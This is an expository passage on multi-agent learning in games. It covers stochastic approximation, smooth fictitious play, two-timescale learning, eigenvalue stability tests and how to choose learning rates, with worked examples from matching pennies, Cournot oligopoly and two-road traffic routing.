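The first condition gives the players unlimited time to move. With λₙ = 1/n², for example, the learning rates add up to only about 1.64, so the players could stall before getting where they were heading. The second condition keeps the total noise finite. With λₙ = 1/n and noise of variance 1, the disturbances from round 100 onwards have a combined standard deviation of about 0.1, and those from round 10,000 onwards about 0.01. A constant learning rate fails the second condition, so its noise never dies away. Leslie and Collins note that λₙ = n^(−ρ) meets both conditions when 0.5 < ρ ≤ 1.

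Play follows the limiting differential equation more and more closely if F is also Lipschitz, the strategies stay bounded, and the noise has bounded variance. Over any window of fixed length in rescaled time, the largest gap between actual play and the solution that begins where play is at the start of the window shrinks to zero as the window moves later and later.

Unlike the accumulation bound, this result covers the long run, but it compares play with a new solution in every window. It doesn't show that play stays near the solution from the original start, and early noise can push the players towards a different equilibrium.

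Even so, if every solution of the differential equation is drawn into one set, the noisy play is also drawn into that set with probability one. Under further conditions, including noise that pushes in every direction, the probability that play settles at an equilibrium is zero if the equation's linear approximation there is unstable.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, in which players best-respond to each other's average past actions, fits this pattern even though nobody in it chooses a learning rate. After t rounds, one more action changes the average to

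new average = (1 − 1/(t + 1)) × old average + 1/(t + 1) × latest action.

Since the latest action is itself a best response, this is the partial best response formula with η = 1/(t + 1).

The limit describes only these averages, not whether two players switch actions in the same rounds. That is why the players in Fudenberg and Levine's example, who earn something only when they choose different actions, can earn nothing in every round while their averages approach an equilibrium.

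In *smooth fictitious play*, each player draws its action at random from a smoothed best response to those averages. The draws are independent in each round, so two players whose averages are near one half now choose different actions about half the time. The limiting equation is

dx/ds = smoothed best response to x − x.

In this example the half-and-half point is unstable if β is below one half, so the noise eventually pushes the players off it and towards choosing different actions.

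Shrinking steps make this process slow. With a learning rate of 1/(t + 1), rescaled time grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each further unit of rescaled time multiplies the total number of rounds by about 2.7. Advancing by one unit takes about 17 more rounds from round 10, and about 1,700 more from round 1,000.

### Estimating payoffs faster than strategies change

Smooth fictitious play requires a player to watch its opponents and to know its own payoff for every combination of actions. Leslie and Collins wanted a rule for players who see only their own payoff after each round and may not even know they are in a game.

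Such a player can estimate what each action is worth by averaging the payoffs it received from that action. But the usual proof that these estimates become accurate assumes that the true values don't change, and here they change whenever an opponent learns. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general. A learner can correctly treat the others as part of the environment when they are fixed, but not during a training run in which all of them are changing.

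In the Leslie and Collins algorithm, each player keeps a mixed strategy and an estimate Q of the value of each action. In every round it makes two updates:

new strategy = (1 − λₙ) × old strategy + λₙ × smoothed best response to Q,

new Q(action played) = old Q(action played) + μₙ × (payoff received − old Q(action played)).

Both λₙ and μₙ satisfy the two conditions on learning rates, and the ratio λₙ/μₙ goes to zero. For instance, λₙ could be 1/n and μₙ n^(−0.6). The learning rate for the strategies is then about 6% of the rate for the estimates at round 1,000, and about 0.4% at round 1,000,000.

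The same small-step argument applies within each player. The opponents' strategies only have to change slowly compared with the player's estimates, so that the estimates can catch up before the true values change much. All the players' strategies can still change at the same rate.

Leslie and Collins prove that the estimation errors go to zero with probability one, and that the strategies follow the same limiting equation as smooth fictitious play. They conclude that play converges with probability one to a smoothed equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and in games with any number of players who all receive the same payoff. For other games, they prove only that if the strategies and estimates converge, the limit is a smoothed equilibrium with correct estimates.

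The players' strategies may not converge. One example is a three-player version of matching pennies, in which player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. For some amounts of smoothing, the limiting equation has a single, unstable equilibrium and a cycle that attracts nearby play. Leslie and Collins show that the probability of reaching the equilibrium is then less than one. They could not show that it is zero, because the noise enters through the estimates and has a vanishingly small effect on the strategies. Their response includes a second algorithm in which each player has its own learning rate.

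Researchers still use this separation between estimates and strategies. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies games where actions also change the situation the players face next. It assumes that each player's value estimates adapt much faster than its strategy. This gives a differential equation for the strategies alone, with the correct values in place of the estimates.

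### Limits that hold only for a while

Stochastic approximation needs learning rates that shrink to zero. If the rate is small but constant, noisy learning can follow a differential equation for a long time and still end up somewhere the equation's solution would never go.

A good example is *cross-learning*, in which a player raises the probability of whatever action it has just taken, by an amount proportional to the payoff. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an action that earns u goes from probability x to x + ηu(1 − x), and all the other probabilities shrink by the factor 1 − ηu. Averaging over the actions that the player might take, the expected change in an action's probability is

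η × x × (expected payoff of the action − player's average payoff).

This is η times the *replicator dynamics*, a standard equation in evolutionary biology for how a type's share of a population changes with its success. As Geng and colleagues recount, Börgers and Sarin showed in 1997 that the replicator dynamics are the continuous-time limit of cross-learning.

The limit holds over a finite horizon. Suppose a single player starts with equal probabilities on two actions, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0.5. Under the replicator dynamics, the player always ends up choosing the better action. Under cross-learning at η = 0.5, the player has a 9% chance of never trying the better action, because each early success with the worse one makes the player more likely to repeat it. At η = 0.1, that chance falls to about one in 120,000. Leslie and Collins point out that this happens because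 the only randomness comes from the strategy that the player is updating. The noise disappears as the strategy gets close to a single action, so players can settle on a combination of actions that isn't an equilibrium.

Games with changing states have another source of noise. In a market, for example, the state might be last month's prices, and firms' choices this month depend on that state and determine the next one. The state keeps jumping however slowly the firms learn, so it can't have a smooth limit.

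Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-Agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-State Markov Games*, divides every update by N and runs N times as many rounds, so 1/N serves as the learning rate η. When N is large, the strategies hardly change while the game passes through its states many times. The limiting equation therefore uses the average update, weighted by how often each state would occur if the players kept their current strategies forever.

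The proof requires update rules and strategies that vary continuously. It also requires the influence of the starting state to fade at some minimum speed, whatever the players' current strategies. In Kerzreho's main example, where players keep a table of estimated values, a small fixed probability of choosing at random helps guarantee that minimum speed.

To bound the error, Kerzreho divides the rounds into blocks short enough that the strategies barely change within each one, but long enough for the states to average out. Blocks of about N^(2/5) rounds work best in his proof and give an error bound of order N^(−1/5). Halving this bound requires a learning rate 32 times smaller, whereas halving the rate was enough in the noiseless case. The true error may well shrink faster than this upper bound.

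Kerzreho developed the method partly to study pricing algorithms that might learn to collude. Researchers studying these algorithms are interested in the learning period itself and can't assume that it ends at a fixed point. His result therefore doesn't assume convergence, as some related work does, but it holds only over a finite horizon. He expects the approximation to last if the limiting equation has a stable equilibrium or cycle that keeps play nearby, and warns that otherwise play may drift away from the equation's solution.

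### A more accurate differential equation

The limiting equation doesn't contain η, so it can't explain why simultaneous and turn-taking players move differently at the same learning rate. Rosca and colleagues add a correction of order η that explains the difference.

Let f and g be the two players' update directions, and let both players have the same learning rate. For simultaneous updates, the corrected equations are

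dp/ds = f − (η/2)(f × ∂f/∂p + g × ∂f/∂q),

dq/ds = g − (η/2)(g × ∂g/∂q + f × ∂g/∂p).

In each bracket the first product is the self term and the second is the interaction term. When the players take turns, one update each with player 1 first, player 1's equation is the same, but the interaction term in player 2's equation changes sign:

dq/ds = g − (η/2)(g × ∂g/∂q − f × ∂g/∂p).

The derivation compares the players' positions after one round with those predicted by the differential equation, and chooses the correction that makes the two agree up to order η². The signs depend on which of the opponent's positions a player responds to. Under continuous updating, the opponent is, on average over a round, halfway through its move. A simultaneous updater uses the opponent's position from the start of the round, so it is half a move behind. When the players take turns, player 2 uses player 1's position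 at the end of the round, so it is half a move ahead.

What is left after the correction is an error of order η³ per round, or order η² over a fixed stretch of time. The matching game has only interaction terms. At η = 0.1 and time 1, the corrected equations give these figures:

| | Corrected equations | Actual play |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.841, 0.764 | 0.847, 0.772 |
| Taking turns, player 1 first | 0.780, 0.710 | 0.777, 0.706 |

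The remaining distances are 0.010 and 0.005, compared with 0.086 and 0.182 for the limiting equation.

The correction can also determine whether the players converge. In an example from Rosca and colleagues with a learning rate of 0.2, players who update at the same time move away from the equilibrium, while players who take turns converge to it.

They then tested the idea on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In a zero-sum version, training both networks simultaneously gave substantially worse images than training them in turns. They then cancelled the interaction terms by adding a penalty to each network's objective. With this change, simultaneous training reached the same peak quality as Adam, a popular and more elaborate training method, but needed more steps. The comparison with Adam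 used the best tenth of the trained models, and cancelling the terms did not help at every learning rate.

But taking turns isn't always better. When Rosca and colleagues split an image classifier into two halves with a shared objective, training the halves in turn was less stable than training them together. When they gave the image generator a different objective, so that the game was no longer zero-sum, the order of updates made little difference.

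In zero-sum and common-payoff games, each corrected equation is still a gradient step on some objective, and that objective shows what each player is in effect trying to achieve. This isn't always possible in other games, because an interaction term need not be the gradient of any function. For these games, Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, build a new objective for every round, treating the opponent's last update direction as a constant. Each objective is accurate only for its own round.

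## Checking whether slow learning settles in a given game

Suppose the two players in matching pennies take turns making full best responses. If both start on heads, Column switches to tails, Row follows, Column switches back to heads, and Row follows again. After four moves they are back where they began, and the cycle repeats forever.

Only one player moves at a time here, so neither acts on old information. The cycle comes from their opposed interests and would remain even if moving simultaneously caused no error. If players circle when they improve in small steps one at a time, simultaneous learners who stay close to that path will circle too.

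### Reading the eigenvalues

The check for whether learning settles starts from the limiting equation, dx/ds = F(x), and a resting point where F is zero, such as a mixed equilibrium. Close to that point F is nearly linear, and a matrix called the *Jacobian* gives how fast each player's update direction changes as each strategy changes. If this matrix has an eigenvalue a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, the corresponding small deviation grows or shrinks like e^(as). If b isn't zero, the deviation also rotates around the resting point.

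One round of actual learning multiplies the same deviation by 1 + η(a + bi). The square of that factor's size is

1 + 2ηa + η²(a² + b²).

At small learning rates, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the sign of a determines the outcome. If a is zero, only the η² term remains.

| Real parts of the eigenvalues | Limiting equation | Simultaneous learning |
|---|---|---|
| All negative | Small deviations die out | Settles if η is small enough |
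| At least one positive | Some deviations grow | Moves away at every η |
| Largest is zero | Linear approximation may not decide | The η² terms can decide |

Cournot's firms belong in the first row. With n identical firms using partial best response, the eigenvalues are −(n + 1)/2 when all the firms move together and −1/2 when output shifts from one firm to another. At η = 1, four firms multiply any shared deviation by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 in each round, so their swings grow by half. At η = 0.1 the factor is 0.75 and the swings disappear, so reducing the learning rate is enough to remove the instability in this game.

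The third row includes the example from Rosca and colleagues in which players converge if they take turns but not if they move simultaneously. The limiting equation, whose eigenvalues are almost exactly i and −i, doesn't distinguish the two cases. At their learning rate of 0.2, simultaneous players move about 2% further from the equilibrium in each round, while players who take turns move closer by less than 0.02% on average.

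Eigenvalues describe the learning dynamics only near one resting point, so a stable equilibrium may still attract few starting points. They also can't be computed where an exact best response jumps, because it has no Jacobian there.

### Potential games and strict equilibria

At a *strict* equilibrium, every player has exactly one best response and is playing it. Small changes in the opponents' strategies don't change that best response, so under partial best response each deviation shrinks by the fraction η in every round, and all the eigenvalues are −1. Gradient players also reach the equilibrium. Near it, their slopes point towards the edge of the range of probabilities and stay well away from zero, so the players reach the edge after a finite number of rounds and stop.

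Slow learning in a potential game usually ends at an equilibrium of this kind. Swenson and colleagues also prove that continuous best-response learning approaches the set of equilibria exponentially fast from almost every starting point.

Nearly all fully mixed equilibria of potential games fail the eigenvalue check. In the matching game, for example, gradient ascent has eigenvalues 2 and −2 at the half-and-half point. Players who start on the line p + q = 1 approach the point, and players who start anywhere else eventually move away from it. In any potential game, the Jacobian is symmetric because it consists of second derivatives of the potential, so its eigenvalues are real. They sum to zero because each player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so at least one is positive unless all are zero.

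### The zero-sum spiral

In the simplest game with a real part of zero, player 1 chooses any number x and wants the product xy to be large, while player 2 chooses any number y and wants it to be small. Their slopes are y and −x, so the limiting equation is

dx/ds = y and dy/ds = −x.

The eigenvalues are i and −i, and the players circle the equilibrium at x = y = 0 without getting closer or further away. When both take a gradient step at once, their new squared distance from the equilibrium is

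(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The terms of order η cancel, but the η² terms don't, so the squared distance from the center grows by a factor of 1 + η² in every round. Geometrically, each step follows a tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside.

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in distance per lap | 37% | 3% |
| Laps needed to double the distance | 2.2 | 22 |
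| Rounds needed to double the distance | about 139 | about 13,860 |

With a learning rate ten times smaller, the distance takes a hundred times as many rounds to double, but it still grows. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the general result that simultaneous gradient steps diverge at every constant learning rate in unconstrained games of this type.

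This is compatible with the limiting equation being accurate over a fixed time T, because the distance grows over that time by a factor of about e^(ηT/2), which approaches 1 as η shrinks. Learning rates that shrink during play can stop the escape. If η is 1/n in round n, the distance less than doubles over an infinite run, because the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum. The players then circle the equilibrium forever at a bounded distance without reaching it.

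Taking turns removes the spiral at a fixed learning rate. If player 2 responds to player 1's new x, the quantity

x² + y² + ηxy

stays exactly the same from round to round. For any η below 2, this keeps the players on an ellipse. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, plot 125 rounds of this game with η = 0.5 and a start at x = y = 35. Players who take turns stay within about 30% of their starting distance from the equilibrium. Simultaneous players would end up more than a million times further away than they started.

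Players on an ellipse never reach the equilibrium, but their average strategies converge to it. In each round x changes by η times y, so after T rounds the average of y is the total change in x divided by ηT. The total change is bounded, so the average approaches zero at the rate 1/T.

Probabilities are bounded, which makes the proof harder. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) proves the 1/T rate for alternating steps in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, provided η is a small constant. Its numerical worst-case analysis suggests that simultaneous steps achieve only the slower 1/√T rate.

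In matching pennies, each simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16η² until a probability reaches 0 or 1. After that, the players keep cycling near those limits. Their average behavior can still settle. A player's *regret* is how much more they would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) shows that in two-action zero-sum games, gradient players' average regret shrinks to zero even at a fixed learning rate. When this happens for both players in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, even if their current strategies stay far from one.

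### Infinitesimal gradient ascent

Singh and colleagues' theorem about average payoffs in all games with two players and two actions each also depends on eigenvalues. Let u be the change in Row's slope when Column goes from never playing its first action to always playing it, and let u′ be the change in Column's slope when Row does the same. The Jacobian has zeros on its diagonal and u and u′ off it, so its eigenvalues are the two square roots of uu′.

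If u or u′ is zero, one player's slope never changes, and that player goes to one end of its range. The other player's slope is then constant as well, so both settle.

If uu′ is positive, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. In the matching game, for example, u and u′ are both 2. From almost every starting point, the players move away from the centre (the point where both slopes are zero) until the limits on their probabilities stop them at a Nash equilibrium on the edge.

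If uu′ is negative, as in matching pennies, where u is 4 and u′ is −4, the eigenvalues are imaginary and the players move along ellipses. If the centre of the ellipses lies outside the range of possible probabilities, the players run into an edge and settle there. If the centre lies inside, it is a mixed equilibrium, and players who start near it follow one ellipse forever. Players who start further out hit an edge, slide along it and leave on a different ellipse, until they reach the largest ellipse that fits inside the range.

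Singh and colleagues then calculate the average payoff over one lap. Each player's deviation from the centre averages zero, and so does the product of the two deviations, so the average payoff equals the payoff at the centre. The players therefore earn their equilibrium payoffs on average, even though they never play the equilibrium.

They extend the theorem to learning rates that shrink over time, such as k^(−2/3) in round k, though they only sketch the proof.

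### Why best responses can settle where gradients circle

Continuous best-response learning does reach the equilibrium of matching pennies. Let a and b be the amounts by which Row's and Column's probabilities of heads exceed one half, and suppose both are positive. Row's best response is heads, so a changes at the rate 1/2 − a. Column's best response is tails, so b changes at the rate −1/2 − b. Adding the two gives

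rate of change of (a + b) = −(a + b).

The same cancellation happens whatever the signs of a and b, if both are measured from one half. The players still circle the equilibrium, but their combined distance from it shrinks like e^(−s). Harris proved that convergence is exponential in zero-sum games in general, as Swenson and colleagues recount.

With a fixed learning rate, the players don't reach the equilibrium. Each time a player crosses one half, it overshoots by up to about η/2, and these overshoots eventually balance the shrinking of the players' combined distance from equilibrium. That distance ends up at roughly (√η)/2, which is about 0.16 at η = 0.1 and 0.05 at η = 0.01. A learning rate a hundred times smaller therefore gets the players only ten times closer.

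With smoothing, the difference between the two rules can be explained by eigenvalues. For smoothed best responses with an entropy penalty, the eigenvalues in matching pennies are −1 ± i/β. The −1 comes from the "minus current strategy" term in the update, since a player who moves partway to a target also gives up part of its old strategy. A gradient step has no such term, so nothing counteracts the circling.

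### So and Ma's test for mixed equilibria

For smoothed best responses in any game, the eigenvalues at a mixed equilibrium have the form −1 + λ/β, where λ depends on the game and the shape of the smoothing penalty. In matching pennies, λ is i or −i, so the eigenvalues' real part stays at −1 however small β is. But if λ has a positive real part, a small enough β makes the eigenvalue's real part positive.

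So and Ma want a test that doesn't depend on which penalty the players use. They start by noting that any small step that raises a player's payoff equals the player's slope multiplied by some positive-definite matrix. Such a matrix turns every direction by less than 90 degrees. Different learning rules correspond to different matrices. A mixed equilibrium is *uniformly stable* if every λ has zero real part, whichever of these matrices each player has.

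Requiring every λ to have a negative real part would rule out every mixed equilibrium, because the λs add up to zero, for the same reason as in a potential game. If one has a negative real part, another must have a positive one. With two players and two actions each, the test depends only on the sign of uu′. Matching pennies passes, and the matching game fails.

The convergence theorem applies to a game with a unique Nash equilibrium, where the condition for uniform stability also holds at all the strategies around that equilibrium. Smoothed best-response learning then converges to the smoothed equilibrium from any start close enough to it, as long as β is small enough for the smoothed equilibrium to be uniformly stable too and

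η ≤ β² / (2(β² + W²)),

where W is the largest size of any λ. In a suitable measure of distance, the players get closer by a factor of at least e^(−η/2) in every round.

In matching pennies with an entropy penalty, W is 1. With β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees convergence at learning rates up to about 0.005. The exact limit, calculated from the eigenvalues, is about 0.02, four times the guaranteed rate. With β = 0.01, the guaranteed rate is only 0.00005.

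As a result, high accuracy takes many rounds. The smoothed equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium by an error of order β, measured as the most a player could still gain by switching. Learning takes on the order of 1/β² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. If β is chosen to suit the number of rounds T, the error is therefore of order T^(−1/2), and making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. So and Ma extend the result to equilibria in which players leave some actions unused, provided those actions would earn strictly less. The learning rate must again be at most a constant times β².

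At mixed equilibria that aren't uniformly stable, smaller steps may not help at all. A round of learning multiplies deviations by

1 − η + ηλ/β.

If the real part of λ is larger than β, this factor's size is above 1 for every η between 0 and 1. In the matching game, one λ is 1/2, so the half-and-half point is unstable whenever β is below 1/2. A proof by So and Ma shows that at every equilibrium that fails their test, at least one penalty causes this instability once β is small. They believe that almost all penalties do, but have not proved it.

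They also connect stability to the players' common interests. Near an equilibrium that passes the test, no joint move gives every player a gain, where a player's gain is what its own change of strategy adds, given what the others now do. The half-and-half point of the matching game lacks this property. If both players move to A, each earns 1. A player who kept mixing while the other moved to A would earn 1/2, so each player's gain is 1/2. The players leave this equilibrium and end up better off.

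For two-player games, *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) had already identified the mixed equilibria that are stable under every smoothed best-response rule. These are the equilibria of games that become zero-sum after a linear change of payoffs. It also shows that the mixed equilibria of potential games are always unstable under these rules, though in the matching game this holds only if the smoothing is light enough.

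### Shapley's and Jordan's games

In the game that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1964, each of two players chooses 1, 2 or 3. A player earns 1 if the opponent's number is one higher than its own (1 counts as one higher than 3) and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both choose all three numbers equally often and earn 1/3 on average.

At that equilibrium, with entropy smoothing, the largest real part of any eigenvalue is −1 + 1/(6β), which is positive if β is below 1/6. With β = 0.1 it is about 0.67, so a small deviation in the worst direction at least nearly doubles every 1/η rounds, which is 10 rounds at η = 0.1 and 100 at η = 0.01. Smaller steps only slow this growth in proportion, whereas in the xy game they also let the players complete more laps before their distance from equilibrium doubled.

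More smoothing can stabilise the equilibrium. With β = 0.2, all the real parts are negative, and players who start nearby settle if η is below about 0.16. Because this game is symmetric, the smoothed equilibrium is exact, so the extra smoothing doesn't reduce accuracy here.

In Jordan's game, the three-player version of matching pennies from the previous section, the largest real part is −1 + 1/(4β), so the equilibrium is unstable when β is below 1/4. In *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, Benaïm and Hirsch find ranges of parameter values for which smoothed fictitious play in this game converges with probability zero. These failures arise when the players learn at equal rates. Leslie and Collins show that very unequal rates can make both equilibria stable.

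The cycles are visible without any calculus. In Shapley's game, if the players start at (1, 2) and take turns to make best responses, they go through

(1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2)

and then return to (1, 2). One of them earns 1 at every point on this cycle, so their combined payoff is 1, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. Jordan's game has a similar cycle of six combinations. Two of the three players succeed at each one, so the average payoff is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

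Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, turn this observation into a general test. They draw an arrow from one combination of actions to another whenever a single player would gain from the switch. In continuous best-response learning, the players' best responses generally change only along these arrows. If a cycle of more than four combinations has no arrow leading out of it, best-response learning and the replicator dynamics both follow it forever when they start close enough. The test depends only on which switches are improvements, not on the exact payoffs.

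For cycles with exits, Biggar and Papadimitriou multiply together one matrix for each switch. The product describes how players' accumulated payoffs for each action change over one lap. Its largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector determine whether the cycle is stable.

Matching pennies also has a cycle with no exit, but the cycle contains only four combinations. Every two-player, two-action game with such a cycle is equivalent to a zero-sum game in terms of the players' incentives, so best-response learning spirals into the mixed equilibrium. In longer cycles, players using fictitious play stay at each combination longer on every lap, by a constant factor, so the latest lap always has a large effect on the averages and they never settle.

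You can't always tell from the arrows alone where learning ends. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproves the conjecture that each set of combinations with no exit corresponds to exactly one attractor of the replicator dynamics. Such a set can contain a point that repels nearby play.

In all these failures, each player's rule tracks only its current strategy. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, allow players extra internal variables, such as a forecast of how payoffs are changing. For any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every action, they construct rules of this kind that converge to it from nearby starting points. But no single rule works in every game, because they also find pairs of games in which any rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one can't learn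 that of the other. Learning some mixed equilibria requires internal variables that are unstable on their own, and a player with such a rule may fail to find its best response even when its opponents' strategies are fixed.

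## Choosing a learning rate: speed against stability

If ten of Cournot's firms use partial best response with η = 0.01, they take 138 rounds to halve their distance from equilibrium. With η = 1/3 they take about four. With η = 1 they don't converge, because any error they share grows by a factor of 4.5 each round. These figures all follow from the eigenvalues at the equilibrium, so we can calculate the highest stable learning rate, and the one that converges fastest, before the firms start to learn.

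### Ten firms in one market

As before, the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing, but there are now n firms. A firm's best response is 6 minus half of its rivals' total output, and in equilibrium each firm sells 12/(n + 1). Let dᵢ be the difference between firm i's output and that amount, and let D be the sum of these differences over all firms. One round of partial best response gives

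new dᵢ = (1 − η)dᵢ − (η/2)(D − dᵢ) = (1 − η/2)dᵢ − (η/2)D.

Subtracting one firm's equation from another's removes D, so the gap between any two firms shrinks by the factor 1 − η/2. Adding up all n equations shows that the error in total output changes by the factor

1 − η(n + 1)/2.

Gaps between firms always shrink. The error in total output grows if its factor is below −1, which happens when η is above 4/(n + 1). This stability threshold agrees with the 2/L condition for gradient steps.

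The long-run speed of learning depends on the factor with the larger absolute value. Raising η from zero shrinks both factors at first, but the factor for total output then passes through zero and becomes increasingly negative. The two have equal absolute values when 1 − η/2 = η(n + 1)/2 − 1. Learning is therefore fastest at η = 4/(n + 2), where the error is multiplied by n/(n + 2) in each round.

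| Firms | Threshold | Fastest rate | Rounds to halve the error at the fastest rate | Rounds at half the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.364 | 0.333 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 0.0396 | 0.0392 | 35 | 70 |

The fastest rate leaves almost no margin for error. With ten firms, it equals the stability threshold for eleven, so one new competitor would keep the market from settling. At half the threshold for ten firms, learning takes just under twice as long as at the fastest rate, but the number of firms could roughly double before play became unstable.

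Theocharis published the case η = 1 in 1960, showing that the equilibrium is neutrally stable with three firms, so swings neither grow nor fade, and unstable with four (Puu, 2006). Palander had presented much of the argument in 1936, and Puu (2008) quotes his conclusion that with three competitors "there remains an endless oscillation". *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (2024) credits Fisher with later showing how much the speed of adjustment matters for convergence when there are many firms.

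Puu also points out that Palander and Theocharis considered only small disturbances. Large swings can't keep growing, because firms can't sell negative amounts. If ten firms start at 1 unit each and use η = 1, each firm's output goes to 1.5, then 0, then 6, and keeps alternating between 0 and 6.

### When each opponent is negligible but the group is not

With enough firms, even a tiny learning rate can be far too high. Suppose 1,000 firms use η = 0.01, and each sells 0.001 less than its equilibrium output of about 0.012. The price is then about 1. Each firm would like to sell about 0.5 more and moves 1% of the way, so it adds 0.005. If only one firm did this, the price would fall by 0.005, which would barely affect its rivals. But all 1,000 firms together add 5 units, which pushes total output well past 12 and the price to zero.

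No single rival matters to any firm here, but the firms' moves add up because they all respond to the same price and so move in the same direction. The threshold for η depends on the whole group, so a player can't tell whether η is small enough by looking at one opponent at a time.

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) find a similar effect in games with random payoffs and many possible actions. The range of learning parameters for which play converges to a stable fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

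Firms that follow different rules may not move in unison. According to *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015), adding competitors can then enlarge the range of stable parameters. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) mixes firms that follow Cournot's rule with more sophisticated firms, and obtains Theocharis's limit of three firms as a special case. In the example above, if only k firms adjust and the rest keep selling the equilibrium amount, the threshold is 4/(k + 1), regardless of how many others there are.

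### The calculation for other games

In many games, deviations rotate around the equilibrium as they shrink. If the limiting equation has an eigenvalue −r + wi, with r positive, the earlier formula for one round of learning shows that the deviation shrinks only if η is below 2r/(r² + w²). Each eigenvalue gives such a limit, and the smallest limit is the stability threshold. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) gives an equivalent rule for gradient learning.

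Rotation makes the limit on the learning rate much lower. The limit is 2 when r = 1 and there is no rotation. In smoothed matching pennies at β = 0.1, where r = 1 and w = 10, it is about 0.02.

If all the eigenvalues are real, the learning rate that converges fastest is 2 divided by the sum of their smallest and largest absolute values. For Cournot's firms, these values are 1/2 and (n + 1)/2, which again gives 4/(n + 2).

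Chasnov and colleagues also give a learning rate that is safe throughout a region around the equilibrium, for players who can only bound these quantities. It is the weakest pull towards the equilibrium anywhere in the region, divided by the square of the largest effect a deviation can have on the players' updates. For ten Cournot firms, this rate is about 0.017, and halving the error takes about 84 rounds instead of four. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that learning can be faster than their guarantee.

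### Drivers on two roads

In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) do the same kind of calculation for traffic. Each member of a large population of size N chooses every day between two identical roads. A road carrying a share x of the traffic delays each of its users by (Nx)ᵖ, so a higher p means that delays rise more steeply. In equilibrium, half of the traffic takes each road, which also minimizes the population's total delay.

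The drivers use *multiplicative weights*, a common learning rule. Each day they multiply the probability of each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's cost, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here ε is the learning rate. If x is the share on the first road, the odds x/(1 − x) change by the factor

exp(−a[xᵖ − (1 − x)ᵖ]), where a = Nᵖ × ln(1/(1 − ε)) ≈ εNᵖ.

The drivers' behavior depends on ε and N only through the effective learning rate a. Near the equal split, each day of learning multiplies the error by 1 − ap/2ᵖ. The stability threshold is therefore a = 2ᵖ⁺¹/p. The error shrinks fastest at half that rate, a = 2ᵖ/p, where the factor is zero. For example, with p = 1 and a = 2, if 40% of drivers take the first road one day, 49.9% take it the next.

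| | p = 1 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest effective rate | 2 | 4 |
| Threshold | 4 | 8 |
| Traffic growth that takes the fastest rate to the threshold | 100% | 19% |
| Highest cost relative to the optimum | 2 times | 16 times |

Above the threshold, almost every start leads to a cycle that repeats every two days. With p = 1 and a = 5.5, the share on the first road alternates between 10% and 90%, and the average cost is 64% above the optimum. As a grows, nearly everyone takes the same road on any given day, and the cost approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum.

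With steep costs, learning can also fail below the threshold. At p = 4 and a = 7, if 40% of drivers start on the first road, they settle at the equal split. If only 10% start there, the share on that road ends up alternating between about 6% and 94%, at more than 11 times the optimal cost. The threshold comes from a linear approximation, so staying below it guarantees only that small disturbances will fade.

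The large steps alone cause these cycles. The limiting equation for multiplicative weights is the replicator dynamics, and *Balancing Traffic in Networks* (2009) shows that its solutions converge to equilibrium in routing games, so they can't cycle. According to the paper, Fischer and Vöcking first suggested this strong form of convergence.

A learning-rate threshold for one rule may not apply to another with the same limiting equation. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three learning rules, including multiplicative weights, that approach the replicator dynamics as the step size shrinks. At finite step sizes, the three can behave very differently, even in symmetric two-player, two-action games.

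### Unequal roads and chaos

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study two roads whose costs rise in proportion to traffic but at different rates. Let b be the share of traffic on the first road in equilibrium. If the two slopes add up to 1, the threshold is

a = 2/(b(1 − b)).

For equal roads this is 8, twice the threshold of 4 above, because each road now has a slope of one half instead of 1. For b = 0.7 it is about 9.5.

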